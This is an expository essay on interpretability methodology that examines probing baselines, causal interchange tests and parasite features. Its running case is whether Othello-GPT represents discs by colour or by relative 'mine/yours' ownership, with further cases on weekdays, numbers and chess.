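Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the length of a message. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the network's activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both had a trained probe, the message would need

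−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

bits, where p(yᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. An answer to which the probe gives 50% costs one bit, and one to which it gives 99% costs about 0.015. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice has to pay for that as well.

Voita and Titov describe two ways to send the labels. In the variational code, Alice also sends the probe's weights, using less precision for those that matter less, and the message length is the bits for the weights plus the bits for the labels. In the online code, she sends only labels. She sends a small first block uncompressed, she and the receiver train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. The message is short if the probe learns the pattern from few examples.

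Both codes separate real labels from random ones where accuracy does not. On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real parts of speech and 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random tags, so by accuracy the random tags looked easier. With the variational code, the real tags took 163 kilobits to encode and the random tags took 267. One layer up, the figures were 85 and 470 kilobits. The codelengths also stayed stable across ten probe settings, unlike the accuracies.

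Like control tasks, this method in its current form doesn't penalise the choice of label, so the label sign(w·h) would again get an excellent score. Voita and Titov do not discuss relabelling, but their setup could include it if the message were kept fixed. Alice would always have to send the colours of the discs. She could use any relabelling, but she would have to explain it to Bob so that he could turn the new labels back into colours.

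Here is a rough estimate for Othello. With a linear probe for colour, Alice needs nearly one bit per disc, or about 34 bits for an average position. With a linear probe for ownership that is right 99.6% of the time, and whose confidence matches its accuracy, she needs between two and three bits for the whole board. She also has to tell Bob once on which moves to reverse the labels, so that he can convert ownership into colour. That takes at most 59 bits, one for each move number. Sending the probe takes far more, about 260,000 bits, because it has 512 weights for each of 64 squares, at 8 bits per weight. The shorter messages would make up for this after roughly 8,300 positions, or 140 games.

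The two ad hoc labels do badly under this rule. To use patched colour, Alice has to say which discs the colour probe got wrong. Since it gets nearly half of them wrong, this takes almost as many bits as sending the colours outright. Telling Bob the sign of w·h doesn't help him work out the colours unless w is related to them.

The result depends on the language Alice and Bob use to describe labels. If they already have a word for "mine", that label needs almost no description, so Goodman's "grue" problem returns. Treating ownership as one of 2⁵⁹ patterns avoids this problem fairly well, because colour is also one of those patterns and gets a description of the same length.

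A more serious weakness is that Alice could also send a nonlinear probe for colour, which multiplies ownership by turn inside the probe. This probe might take up to twice as many weights, because each square would need two hidden units, but it would compress the colours about as well. The code therefore shows that relabelling gives a short description of the data, but it gives little reason to prefer "linear in ownership" to "nonlinear in colour". To choose between them, we need to know which variable the later layers use.

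### How much was there to find?

A high score may also reflect how much anyone could guess without the network. Pranjal Garg proposes to read every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score possible from a stated set of simple inputs, O. The ceiling is the best score possible from everything the network receives, I. For a numerical target T, both use the share of variance explained:

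floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the uncertainty about T that remains once O is known. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the probe's normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

When T is a category, such as the state of a square, Garg uses accuracy in place of variance explained.

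Comparing a probe with a predictor that sees only the text can change how we interpret a published result. Earlier research found that linear probes could predict the coordinates of places in New York City from the activations of Llama-2, with scores of 0.22 for the smallest model and 0.36 for the largest. Garg trained a predictor only on short runs of letters from the places' names, and it scored 0.33. We therefore can't tell from the probes' scores whether they reflect an internal map of the city or clues in the names, such as the name of a borough.

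For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg used three floors. The first uses only the move number and the square's position. The second adds information about the last few moves. The third adds which player placed a disc on the square and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if discs never flipped. Garg then trained new probes on the original Othello-GPT, using positions from 1,000 random games. The linear probe scored 0.745 with absolute labels and 0.986 with relative ones.

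| What the floor knows | Floor, absolute labels | Headroom recovered by linear probe | Floor, relative labels | Headroom recovered by linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 33% | 0.62 | 96% |
| Recent moves as well | 0.66 | 24% | 0.66 | 96% |
| Who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | −30% | 0.81 | 92% |

With the third floor, all the headroom comes from flips. The linear probe for colour scored below this floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that it detects the effects of flips. The nonlinear one scored 0.89, recovering 45% of the headroom. Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original studies, and treats their scores as lower bounds.

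The −30% exaggerates the linear colour probe's shortfall. Garg set each floor using the best of several types of predictor, and the one that reached 0.80 was nonlinear. A linear predictor with the same information reached 0.76, and the colour probe is only about 1.5 percentage points below that. The ownership result is much more robust. Garg warns that a floor that approximated flips by a rule of thumb would be higher and would reduce the score, but it would have to reach about 0.97 before the ownership probe's share of the headroom fell to a half.

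This analysis also counts against the suspicion that the new label succeeds because it is easier to guess. The floors for colour and ownership are almost the same at every level, so ownership is not noticeably easier to predict without the network. Yet switching to ownership made the task far easier for a linear probe with access to the network.

Garg recommends stating the target and both sets of inputs before looking at the probe scores, because a different floor can change the conclusion. Even then, the method can't detect a label defined from the activations. A linear probe would score 1 on sign(w·h) and recover all the headroom, even if the label meant little. Garg acknowledges that the method also doesn't test whether the network uses what the probe reads.

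### Swapping a variable between two runs

Causal tests examine whether the network uses a variable. One of the most common is the interchange intervention, in which a researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, and copies part of the source's activation into the base run. Geiger and colleagues define it as fixing a variable to the value it would have had on a different input. The researcher writes the hypothesis about the network as a simple algorithm and uses it to predict the resulting output. Interchange accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the prediction is right.

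Suppose the hypothesis is that Othello-GPT uses the ownership of E6. E6 is mine in the base game and yours in the source game. We replace only the part of the base game's activation that supposedly stores E6's ownership with the same part from the source game. The network should then predict the moves that are legal on the base board with E6 flipped. If it predicts something else, either the network doesn't use that variable or we copied the wrong part.

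If a variable lies along one direction, we can write the swap as

h′ = h_base + [w·(h_source − h_base)] v,

where w is the direction that reads the variable, v is the direction that writes it, and w·v = 1. The birth-year transplants in Llama-2 from the first section were swaps of this kind, with the same direction for reading and writing. An advantage over adding an arbitrary multiple of a vector is that the swapped-in value comes from a real run, so it is one that the network does produce. The rest of the activation comes from another input, though, so the combination may still be one that never occurs naturally.

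More generally, the researcher uses an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns the activation into a new list of numbers. They swap the entries that stand for the variable and then apply φ in reverse. In distributed alignment search, a popular method, φ is trained until the swaps have the predicted effects. The test is therefore partly fitted to the answer it is meant to check, and its value depends on how flexible φ is.

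### Why the map needs a limit

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* considers what happens when φ can be any reversible function. Its theorem that any algorithm can then be matched to any network rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
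- The network is large enough, and ordered in the right way, for the algorithm's steps to fit into it.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption matters because, if every activation identifies its input, an unrestricted φ can act as a lookup table. It can identify the two inputs, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and return an activation that makes the network produce that output. The network would then pass the test because φ implements the algorithm.

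The researchers used neural networks of limited size as the maps and trained them on examples. In one task, they gave a small three-layer network the pair-matching problem from the third section. With linear maps, the interchange accuracy for the standard algorithm dropped substantially at the third layer. With nonlinear maps, it was close to perfect at every layer, and it exceeded 80% even when the three-layer network's weights were random.

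They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size tested. The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout training. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task.

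The simplified Othello activation stores ownership m and turn t separately, and we assume that the later layers use only m. Let φ be a map that replaces m with the colour c = m·t, which is reversible because m = c·t. To test colour, we take c from the source run, keep t from the base run, and convert back to m and t. The disc then has the source's colour, the network predicts the right moves for that board, and colour passes the test perfectly. Ownership also passes, with a linear map. If we allow both maps, we can't use interchange accuracy to determine which variable the network uses.

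So the limit on φ has to be part of the hypothesis under test, because if any map is allowed, the claim that the network uses colour is nearly certain to pass. Requiring a linear map makes the claim testable: it is false for colour in this example, and it can be false for ownership too. But anyone who allows only linear maps can't cite the linearity of what they find as a discovery, because the method could not have found anything else. They learn that this label passes under the limit and that other labels fail.

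The justification for a linear limit in particular is less clear. The researchers write that linear maps closely match the model's own progress, which inclines them to support the linear representation hypothesis, but they say they can't turn this intuition into an argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can partly learn the task.

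Testing on new kinds of input helps show whether the network uses a variable or the label merely fits. When the researchers trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, the interchange accuracy was low, so the map had learned something about particular names and not a general variable. Geiger and colleagues want an explanation to predict how a system will handle new cases, and this is their main justification for limiting φ. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues see linearity as a useful working limit that may not hold for some networks.

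### Linear maps can also invent a variable

Some of the same researchers then found that requiring linearity isn't enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes false variables that pass interchange tests by joining two unrelated directions. One direction separates the inputs as the hypothesis requires, and the other changes the output as it requires, but the network doesn't connect them.

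Their thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly uses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1), but connect it to nothing downstream, so it can't affect the output. They then consider the absurd hypothesis that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

We can put numbers on this. Let the first coordinate of the activation be the useless gender neuron, and let the second be grammatical number, with −½ for singular and +½ for plural. "The man" is (−1, −½) and "the woman" is (+1, −½). Choose the diagonal between the two axes as both the reading and the writing direction, so that w = v = (1, 1)/√2. Swapping this component from "the woman" into "the man" gives

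h′ = (−1, −½) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, +½).

The swap moves the activation along the directions for gender and number at once, so the difference in gender changes the second coordinate, which encodes number, to that of a plural. The model then switches from "is" to "are", even though gender never influences the verb when the model runs normally.

In this example φ is a rotation, so w and v must be the same direction. This limits the leak, because the change in number can be at most half the difference in gender. A general linear map can read along one direction and write along another, and can make the change as large as needed. Sutter and colleagues prove that such an invertible linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

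They then looked for such features in real models, using maps that rotate the activation and then apply a general linear map to just two of the resulting coordinates. In Pythia-1B, these maps made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone had a much less consistent effect.

The other case is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed the false variable. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens, and an interpretability benchmark had suggested that language models might use a "carry the one" variable too. If a model does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the more flexible maps succeeded.

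Sutter and colleagues give two reasons to think that the model didn't use the carry variable the map had found. First, they moved activations to different points in the map's plane and recorded the output at each one. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions lined up for a variable that the model does use, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Second, they deleted the plane from the activation. Accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%. Networks can compensate for deleted parts, as they point out, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model didn't need the plane. The model might also store a carry variable nonlinearly.

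In the 2023 Othello-GPT interventions, adding a fixed vector for a square changed the predicted moves. It seems unlikely that "mine" is a parasite here, because Nanda and colleagues got their directions from probes trained only to read the board. Training never rewarded those probes for steering the output, so nothing pushed them toward a second, unrelated direction. A probe could still land on a steering direction by coincidence, a possibility that Sutter and colleagues raise. But the coincidence would have to recur across the board, and for each square it would have to affect only the moves that depend on that square. The deletion test would be a useful check, because if the network relies on ownership, removing those directions should make it predict many more illegal moves.

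### Starting from the network instead of the label

In all of these tests, the researcher proposes a label and then looks for it. The network's weights are another kind of evidence, because training fixed them before anyone proposed a label.

As with neuron 1393, one can check whether later parts of the network read from the proposed direction, and also whether earlier parts write to it. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, so a group of neurons whose weights had similarities of 0.5 with the proposed direction would stand out. This check would show that the network doesn't use the disconnected gender neuron, because that neuron has no outgoing weights. For a swap with separate reading and writing directions, the check should show that the network itself connects the two.

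The check is less decisive in real networks, where many neurons may each read a direction weakly, and some may read it because it overlaps with another variable they use. Interpreting the weights usually requires a probe as well, and Nanda's early draft showed how that can mislead. It is safer to start with a neuron and work out from its behaviour what it responds to, which is how Nanda arrived at "mine". A label found this way has better support than one found by trying many labels until one matches the weights.

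Unsupervised methods apply the same idea to the whole activation at once. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns a large set of directions without labels, such that each activation is approximately a sum of a few of them. If some of the directions it learned from Othello-GPT tracked ownership and none tracked colour, the researcher's choice of label could not have caused the difference. Othello-GPT is convenient for this test because the true board is always known.

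These methods also have weaknesses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights, so researchers again need to compare against an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues suspect that an autoencoder could merge two unrelated directions into one feature, much as their linear maps did. The researcher also has to match the learned directions to labels afterwards, which again means searching through many candidates. Comparing 2,000 directions with 128 labels takes 256,000 comparisons, and a few will look good by luck. And because a sparse autoencoder describes every activation as a sum of directions, it assumes a form of linearity. It can help a researcher decide between colour and ownership, but it might miss a variable that the network stored in another way.

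## Has the "mine and yours" description held up since 2023?

Linear probes can read the board almost perfectly with relative labels, but those labels may still not match the variables the network itself uses. Ownership, like colour before it, could be an approximation of some better description, close enough for a probe to score well. Since 2023, researchers have studied Othello-GPT's individual neurons and trained networks on other games, and some of their findings don't fit neatly into a description of the board as 64 squares marked mine, yours or empty. The 2023 paper had already reported the first such results.

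### Flipped discs

One was the separate linear code for discs that the latest move flipped, which Nanda and colleagues had not expected. A flip is the difference between one board and the next, so it would be useful to a program that updates a stored board after every move. A transformer can't work that way, because each update would need the finished result of the previous one. A 60-move game would therefore take about 60 layers, and Othello-GPT has eight.

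The flips fit relative labels better than absolute ones. The opponent has just moved, so any disc that has just flipped belongs to the opponent and is "yours" from the viewpoint of the player to move. A single direction for "just flipped" can therefore always go with "yours", whereas with colour labels it would have to go with white after white's moves and with black after black's. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked at the four neurons that responded most specifically to a flip on the square G2. Two of them wrote "G2 is yours" into the residual stream, and the other two did something else related to G2.

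Since the network stores this redundant variable, it might also store the board twice. Singh and colleagues tested this with a probe that read the relative board after layer 5 with 99.4% accuracy. For each square, they removed the two directions the probe relied on from the activations, then trained a new probe on what was left. It scored 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three answers, which suggests there is no second linear copy of the relative board. The figure is a little odd, because a probe that always answered "empty" should be right on nearly half the squares. Either it is an average over the three classes or the retrained probe did worse than that. The test also couldn't have found a second copy that labelled pieces black and white, because a linear probe for ownership couldn't read it. The evidence against such a copy is still the failure of the colour probes.

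### Moves before the board

The endgame is a bigger problem for this description. If Othello-GPT first computes the board and then uses it to find the legal moves, the board should be complete in an earlier layer than the moves. For each position, Nanda and colleagues found the first layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right. They also applied the network's final output step to every layer to find the first one whose top predictions matched the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on.

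Nanda and colleagues checked whether the network computes legal moves before the full board only because it doesn't track squares that are irrelevant to the next move. When they required only the squares that make each legal move legal, the moves still often came first. They suspect that the network can use simpler cues late in the game, when few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move.

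The network still uses the relative board in the endgame. On 1,000 positions from after move 30, editing the board along the probe's directions cut the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, about as low as in the main experiment. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits may work side by side, or that early layers make a quick guess which later layers refine using the board. On either account, the "mine" and "yours" labels still hold, but the network doesn't compute every prediction from a finished board.

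### Many small rules

In 2024, researchers who reverse-engineered individual neurons in Othello-GPT argued that the model has no single procedure for working out the board. Their best guess was that it adds up many independent rules of thumb, each about a small part of the board, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a more compact algorithm.

Singh and colleagues give an example of such a rule from one neuron in layer 1. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is a reasonable guess because the opponent has just played A4, and any discs that move captured along the row are now the opponent's. But the rule applies even if there was nothing to capture. When the guess is wrong, other rules have to outweigh it, and the network reaches the right answer a few layers later.

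On this account, "E6 is mine" is less like an entry in a table than a running total of evidence from the rules, at least in the early layers. That fits the accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' relative probes, which rose from 90.9% at the first layer they measured to 99.6% near the end. The account refines the relative description rather than replacing it, because the rules still provide evidence about whether a disc is mine or yours.

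Singh and colleagues then automated the search for rules. They described each neuron with a decision tree, which predicts how active the neuron will be from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the position. The questions could be about whether a square is mine, yours or empty, which square the opponent just played, and which discs just flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced neurons like these with the outputs of their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

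A few facts about ownership, flips and the latest move can therefore stand in for a large part of the network. That is good evidence for the relative labels, but the trees were never given black and white labels, so we can't say how much worse those would have done. The result would depend on whether the trees were also given whose turn it is. Nanda's neuron 1393, for example, responds when C0 is empty, D1 is yours and E2 is mine. A tree given the colours but not the turn can't express this rule, because it can't distinguish that position from one with the owners reversed. A tree that is also given the turn needs four questions instead of three, which just fits within the limit. Colour labels would then do worse only on rules that involve four or more squares. I expect relative labels would still do better, but perhaps by less than they did with linear probes.

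The trees also leave a good deal unexplained. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 fell short of the 70% mark, and the network doesn't rely only on the neurons that passed. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues picked two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern held with positions where only the other did. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 28.7% of the first group and 9.4% of the second. The neurons evidently do what their trees describe, but in most cases the network still found the move without them.

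### What sparse autoencoders found

All the results so far began with labels that a researcher had chosen. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels, so it could in principle have found "mine" and "yours" too, but early attempts mostly failed to find them.

In a 2024 experiment, a researcher trained a copy of Othello-GPT and then a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features to test whether any single feature could pick out a given state of a given square, such as "E6 is mine". To pass, a feature had to be more active on a random position with that state than on a random position without it at least 90% of the time. Linear probes passed for 180 of the 192 combinations of square and state. The autoencoder passed for 9, all of which were about whether a square was empty. Changing the layer and the autoencoder's design raised the number to 33. The copy played worse than the original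 and made illegal predictions about 5% of the time, but another team got very similar results on the original network.

This could mean that "E6 is mine" isn't a natural unit for the network, or that the autoencoder is a poor detector of natural units. The second seems at least as likely. Training penalises an autoencoder for using many features at once, so if certain groups of discs often occur together, it can do better with one feature for the whole group than with one for each disc. The experiment also scored the features only against mine, yours and empty, so it lacks the comparison we most want, between features that track ownership and features that track colour.

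*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders give a more robust view of how features combine than linear probes, which mainly detect whatever is useful for classification. In its account, early layers represent fixed properties such as the edges of the board, and deeper layers represent changes to the discs. If that is right, single squares may be the wrong size of unit even though "mine" and "yours" are the right kind of label. But adding the direction for one square changes the network's moves just as the rules require, and that result stands even if an autoencoder fails to list the direction.

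### The whole board, or only the legal moves?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, raised a more basic doubt about whether these networks rely on the board at all. They judged a network by how it generalises rather than by what a probe can read from it. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled examples, and looked at how it labelled other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to games that reach the same board by different orders of moves, and should not consistently give the same label to games with different boards. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels and scaled the scores so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

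| Transformer | Treats the same board alike | Tells different boards apart |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Training on Othello did not improve the first score and lowered the second. To see which boards the trained network confused, Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of different boards that allow the same moves with pairs that don't. The network scored 0.46 on the first kind and 0.63 on the second. They also trained a network with another architecture, Mamba, to reconstruct the board. It often got squares wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the right moves. They concluded that the networks are biased towards the set of legal next moves rather than the board itself.

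This experiment is the clearest case for a third description, in which the important variable is which moves are legal now rather than colour or ownership, but I don't think it establishes that description. All of its positions came from the first ten moves of a game, and from different orderings of the same moves. Boards that allow the same moves also tend to look alike, so even a network that tracked every disc might fail to distinguish them.

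Another of Vafa and colleagues' results suggests the opposite. They trained networks to predict whether black or white had more discs on the board, which depends on every disc, not just those that affect the next move. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for one trained from scratch. A network that had retained only which moves were legal would have benefited much less from its earlier training.

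The method can't distinguish between relative and absolute labels, because it only tests whether two games have reached the same board. As long as nobody has passed, the number of discs determines whose turn it is, so two games with the same pattern of mine and yours also have the same colours. Vafa and colleagues count this insensitivity as an advantage over ordinary probes, whose results depend on how the researcher describes the board. It is an advantage for their question, but it means that even a perfect score would not have favoured either colour or ownership.

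### Other networks and other rules

A description that works only in one network could be an accident of that network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. With the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. They then compared the models in pairs, without probes. They mapped one model's final-layer activations linearly onto the other's for the same positions and measured how well the two matched. On random games, the similarity was between 73% and 97%. They consider this much stronger evidence that language models learn the board than the earlier probing studies provided.

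There are two reasons to be more cautious. First, Yuan and Søgaard compared versions of the models trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, these versions made illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time, so whatever they shared was not a reliable grasp of the board. Second, linear maps can make even unrelated things look similar. In a different comparison, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) found in *MetaOthello* that shuffled probe directions reached a similarity of 0.68 once they had rotated one set to fit the other. That number doesn't apply directly to Yuan and Søgaard's models, but it shows why their similarity scores need a baseline.

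No linear map turns colour into ownership, so two networks that match well probably share a code. But even a perfect match would not show whether that code represents colour or ownership.

Chawla and colleagues' main experiments are more useful here because they changed the game's rules. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two of the trapped discs. In another, it removes the trapped discs, and a player may move next to any disc of their own. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty worked for every variant. The researchers also trained single networks on a mixture of two games and found that they could edit the board in one game with a probe direction from the other nearly as well as with that game's own direction. The relative labels therefore carried over to rules that nobody had in mind in 2023. Predicting this wasn't very risky, though, since in all of these games two players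 with identical powers take turns.

None of this settles whether "mine" should be defined by the player to move or by odd and even moves. The two definitions differ only after a pass. In Chawla and colleagues' games, a pass has its own token, so the turn probably still alternates with every token. The original Othello-GPT has no pass token, so after a pass, a network that tracked odd and even moves would start predicting moves for the wrong player. Many of those moves would be illegal, but only 0.01% of Othello-GPT's top predictions are. Unless positions after a pass are extremely rare in the test games, the network must be tracking the player to move.

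Passes might explain part of the probes' drop in accuracy towards the end of the game, when players also tend to run out of moves. Nanda and colleagues, who found this drop, defined "mine" by odd and even moves. If their test games included passes, the probes could have read the network's board correctly and still been marked incorrect on every disc, because the labels were wrong. Testing the probes only on positions after a pass, with both definitions, would show whether this happened.

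### Chess

Chess is a harder test for relative labels because the two sides are not interchangeable. White's pawns move up the board and black's move down, so knowing that a pawn is "mine" isn't enough to tell where it can go. Tracking colour is therefore useful for predicting chess moves in a way that it isn't for Othello-GPT's task.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained 8-layer and 16-layer transformers on the text of 16 million human games, read one character at a time. Linear probes classified each square as empty or holding one of 12 kinds of piece with up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% on an untrained network. Karvonen then picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square, for example "my pawn on C2". This edit raised the share of the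 larger network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%.

The blog post about this work, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), reports that the network represents pieces as "my" and "their" rather than black and white. According to the post, Nanda's result suggested how to train the probes, which then worked almost at once. So the relabelling helped someone make a discovery outside Othello.

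But Karvonen's probes don't show that the chess network's code is relative. Karvonen trained one set on white's moves and a separate set on black's. Within either set, "my pawn" and "white pawn" are the same label or exact opposites, so a linear probe will do equally well with both. The edits have the same limitation, since their directions came from the same probes. Running one player's probe on the other player's turns, as Nanda did for Othello, would show whether the network's code for a pawn depends on the piece's colour or on whose turn it is. For pawns in particular, the answer could well differ from Othello's.

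## Do other apparent counterexamples yield to relabelling?

Othello-GPT isn't the only network in which a variable looked nonlinear at first. Similar problems have arisen with weekdays, numbers, the truth of negated sentences and the memory of small recurrent networks. Relabelling the variable resolves some of these cases much better than others.

### Weekdays and months

The simplest linear account of weekdays places them along one direction, with Monday at one end and Sunday at the other. That puts Sunday and Monday as far apart as possible, although they are neighbours. Reordering the days doesn't solve the problem, because the week is a cycle and any order along a line separates at least one pair of neighbouring days.

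Language models use circles instead, as Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped similar directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, then looked for clusters that don't break up into simpler features, without searching for weekdays specifically.

They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Their examples are latitude and longitude for independent parts, and dog breeds, if each breed has its own direction, for parts that are never active together. Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so their test uses two scores. The first is the least information that the two coordinates share under any rotation, which was 0.95 bits for GPT-2's weekdays. The second is the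 largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a straight line, which was 47.5% for weekdays. A high first score and a low second one suggest an irreducible feature. Among 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, weekdays ranked 9th on the two scores combined, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. All three formed circles with their members in the right order.

Taken literally, the second condition would make any seven separate points reducible, because a line through one of them contains a seventh of the data. Someone could then describe the weekdays as seven one-dimensional features whose directions happen to lie in a plane. The best evidence against this description is that Mistral 7B also uses the space between the days, placing "very early on Monday" towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

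The new labels are the coordinates of a point on a circle. If we number the days d from 0 to 6, they are

x = cos(2πd/7), y = sin(2πd/7).

A linear probe can read both, and moving forward by k days is a rotation by k sevenths of a turn.

A good fit to these labels is weak evidence on its own. Engels and colleagues fitted their probe to the first five principal components of the activations. If those components depended only on the day, a linear probe would explain about 83% of the variation in x even if the model had placed the seven days at random. For twelve months, the figure would be about 45%.

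The interventions are much stronger evidence. Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", replaced the day's point on the circle with another day's, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also moved the point to places where no weekday lies, and Mistral's answer followed the angle. A plane from the sparse autoencoder, rather than from a probe fitted to weekdays, worked nearly as well. It was also more robust when used two layers earlier, where the new answer still scored well above the old one. With the ordinary probe from the same layer, the two answers scored about the same.

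No linear probe had failed here. A probe with seven possible answers can read the day from the circle by giving day k the score

x·cos(2πk/7) + y·sin(2πk/7),

which is highest for the right day. What failed was the claim that each feature takes up one dimension. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) had called the first version of the paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, and they defined the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that all representations are one-dimensional lines. The published version splits the hypothesis in two. One part is that claim, which the paper disputes, and the other is that a model's state is a sparse sum of its features, which it doesn't. In a footnote, the authors credit discussion of the first version for this distinction and agree that circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. They also added "One-Dimensionally"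 to the title.

So the meaning of "linear" changed more than the label did, in the same direction as Olah's restatement. The change was made openly, and the one-dimensional claim still counts as refuted.

The circle was later found to explain less of the calculation than it had seemed to. Engels and colleagues had called it the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, which suggests that a model finds the month six months after August by rotating. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When they copied the part of the activation that holds the result from a prompt about months into an ordinary addition prompt, the model answered with the sum, such as 14, more than 60% of the time and never with a month. The 60% figure includes some odd cases in which it answered 114.

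Their probes found a circle at the word for the day or month throughout the model. At the end of the prompt, where layer 18 does the addition, they found no reliable circle until layers 22 to 25. The two studies are compatible because Engels and colleagues made their edits at the word itself, before the model copied the information to the end of the prompt. The circle stores the input, but the addition in this model uses another variable.

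### Numbers

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, concluded from probes and interventions that language models represent each digit of a number separately, on its own circle of ten points. The more obvious label for a number is its size, which linear probes can recover reasonably well, as with the birth years in Llama-2-7B. But a single direction for size would have to be very precise to keep 349 apart from 350, and we would expect near misses when a model using it gets a sum wrong. Levy and Geva had observed that the mistakes tend to be in individual digits, so a model might answer 450 instead of 350.

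Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a different replacement, a generalised helix. Its coordinates are the number n itself and a pair

cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)

for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. This makes nine coordinates, although the sine for T = 2 is zero for every whole number. The old label survives as one of the nine, so size was incomplete rather than wrong.

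Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models they studied add a and b by building the helix for a + b from the helices for a and b. They tested how well a simplified activation could replace the real one. In some layers, the nine coordinates of the helix for a + b worked better than the top 27 principal components of the activations.

A helix with enough periods can fit anything, because a full set of waves can reproduce any pattern over a hundred numbers. The helix claim is informative only because a few periods are enough and the others fail. Feucht and colleagues checked this in Llama-3.1-8B by training probes for every period from 1 to 150, and could reliably recover only 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

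Feucht and colleagues then used the probes to change answers about dates. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, so setting the circles to the values for 6 should turn the answer from July into June. This was a risky prediction because the probes had been trained only on sums such as 8 + 5, but edits of this kind generally worked. However, the edits had to be ten times the natural strength, which the researchers take as a sign that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

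The neurons fit the account too. Switching off 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, cut the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, each with its own period. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing those two moved probability from the right answer to the numbers next to it. Such neurons would serve no purpose if the model stored only size.

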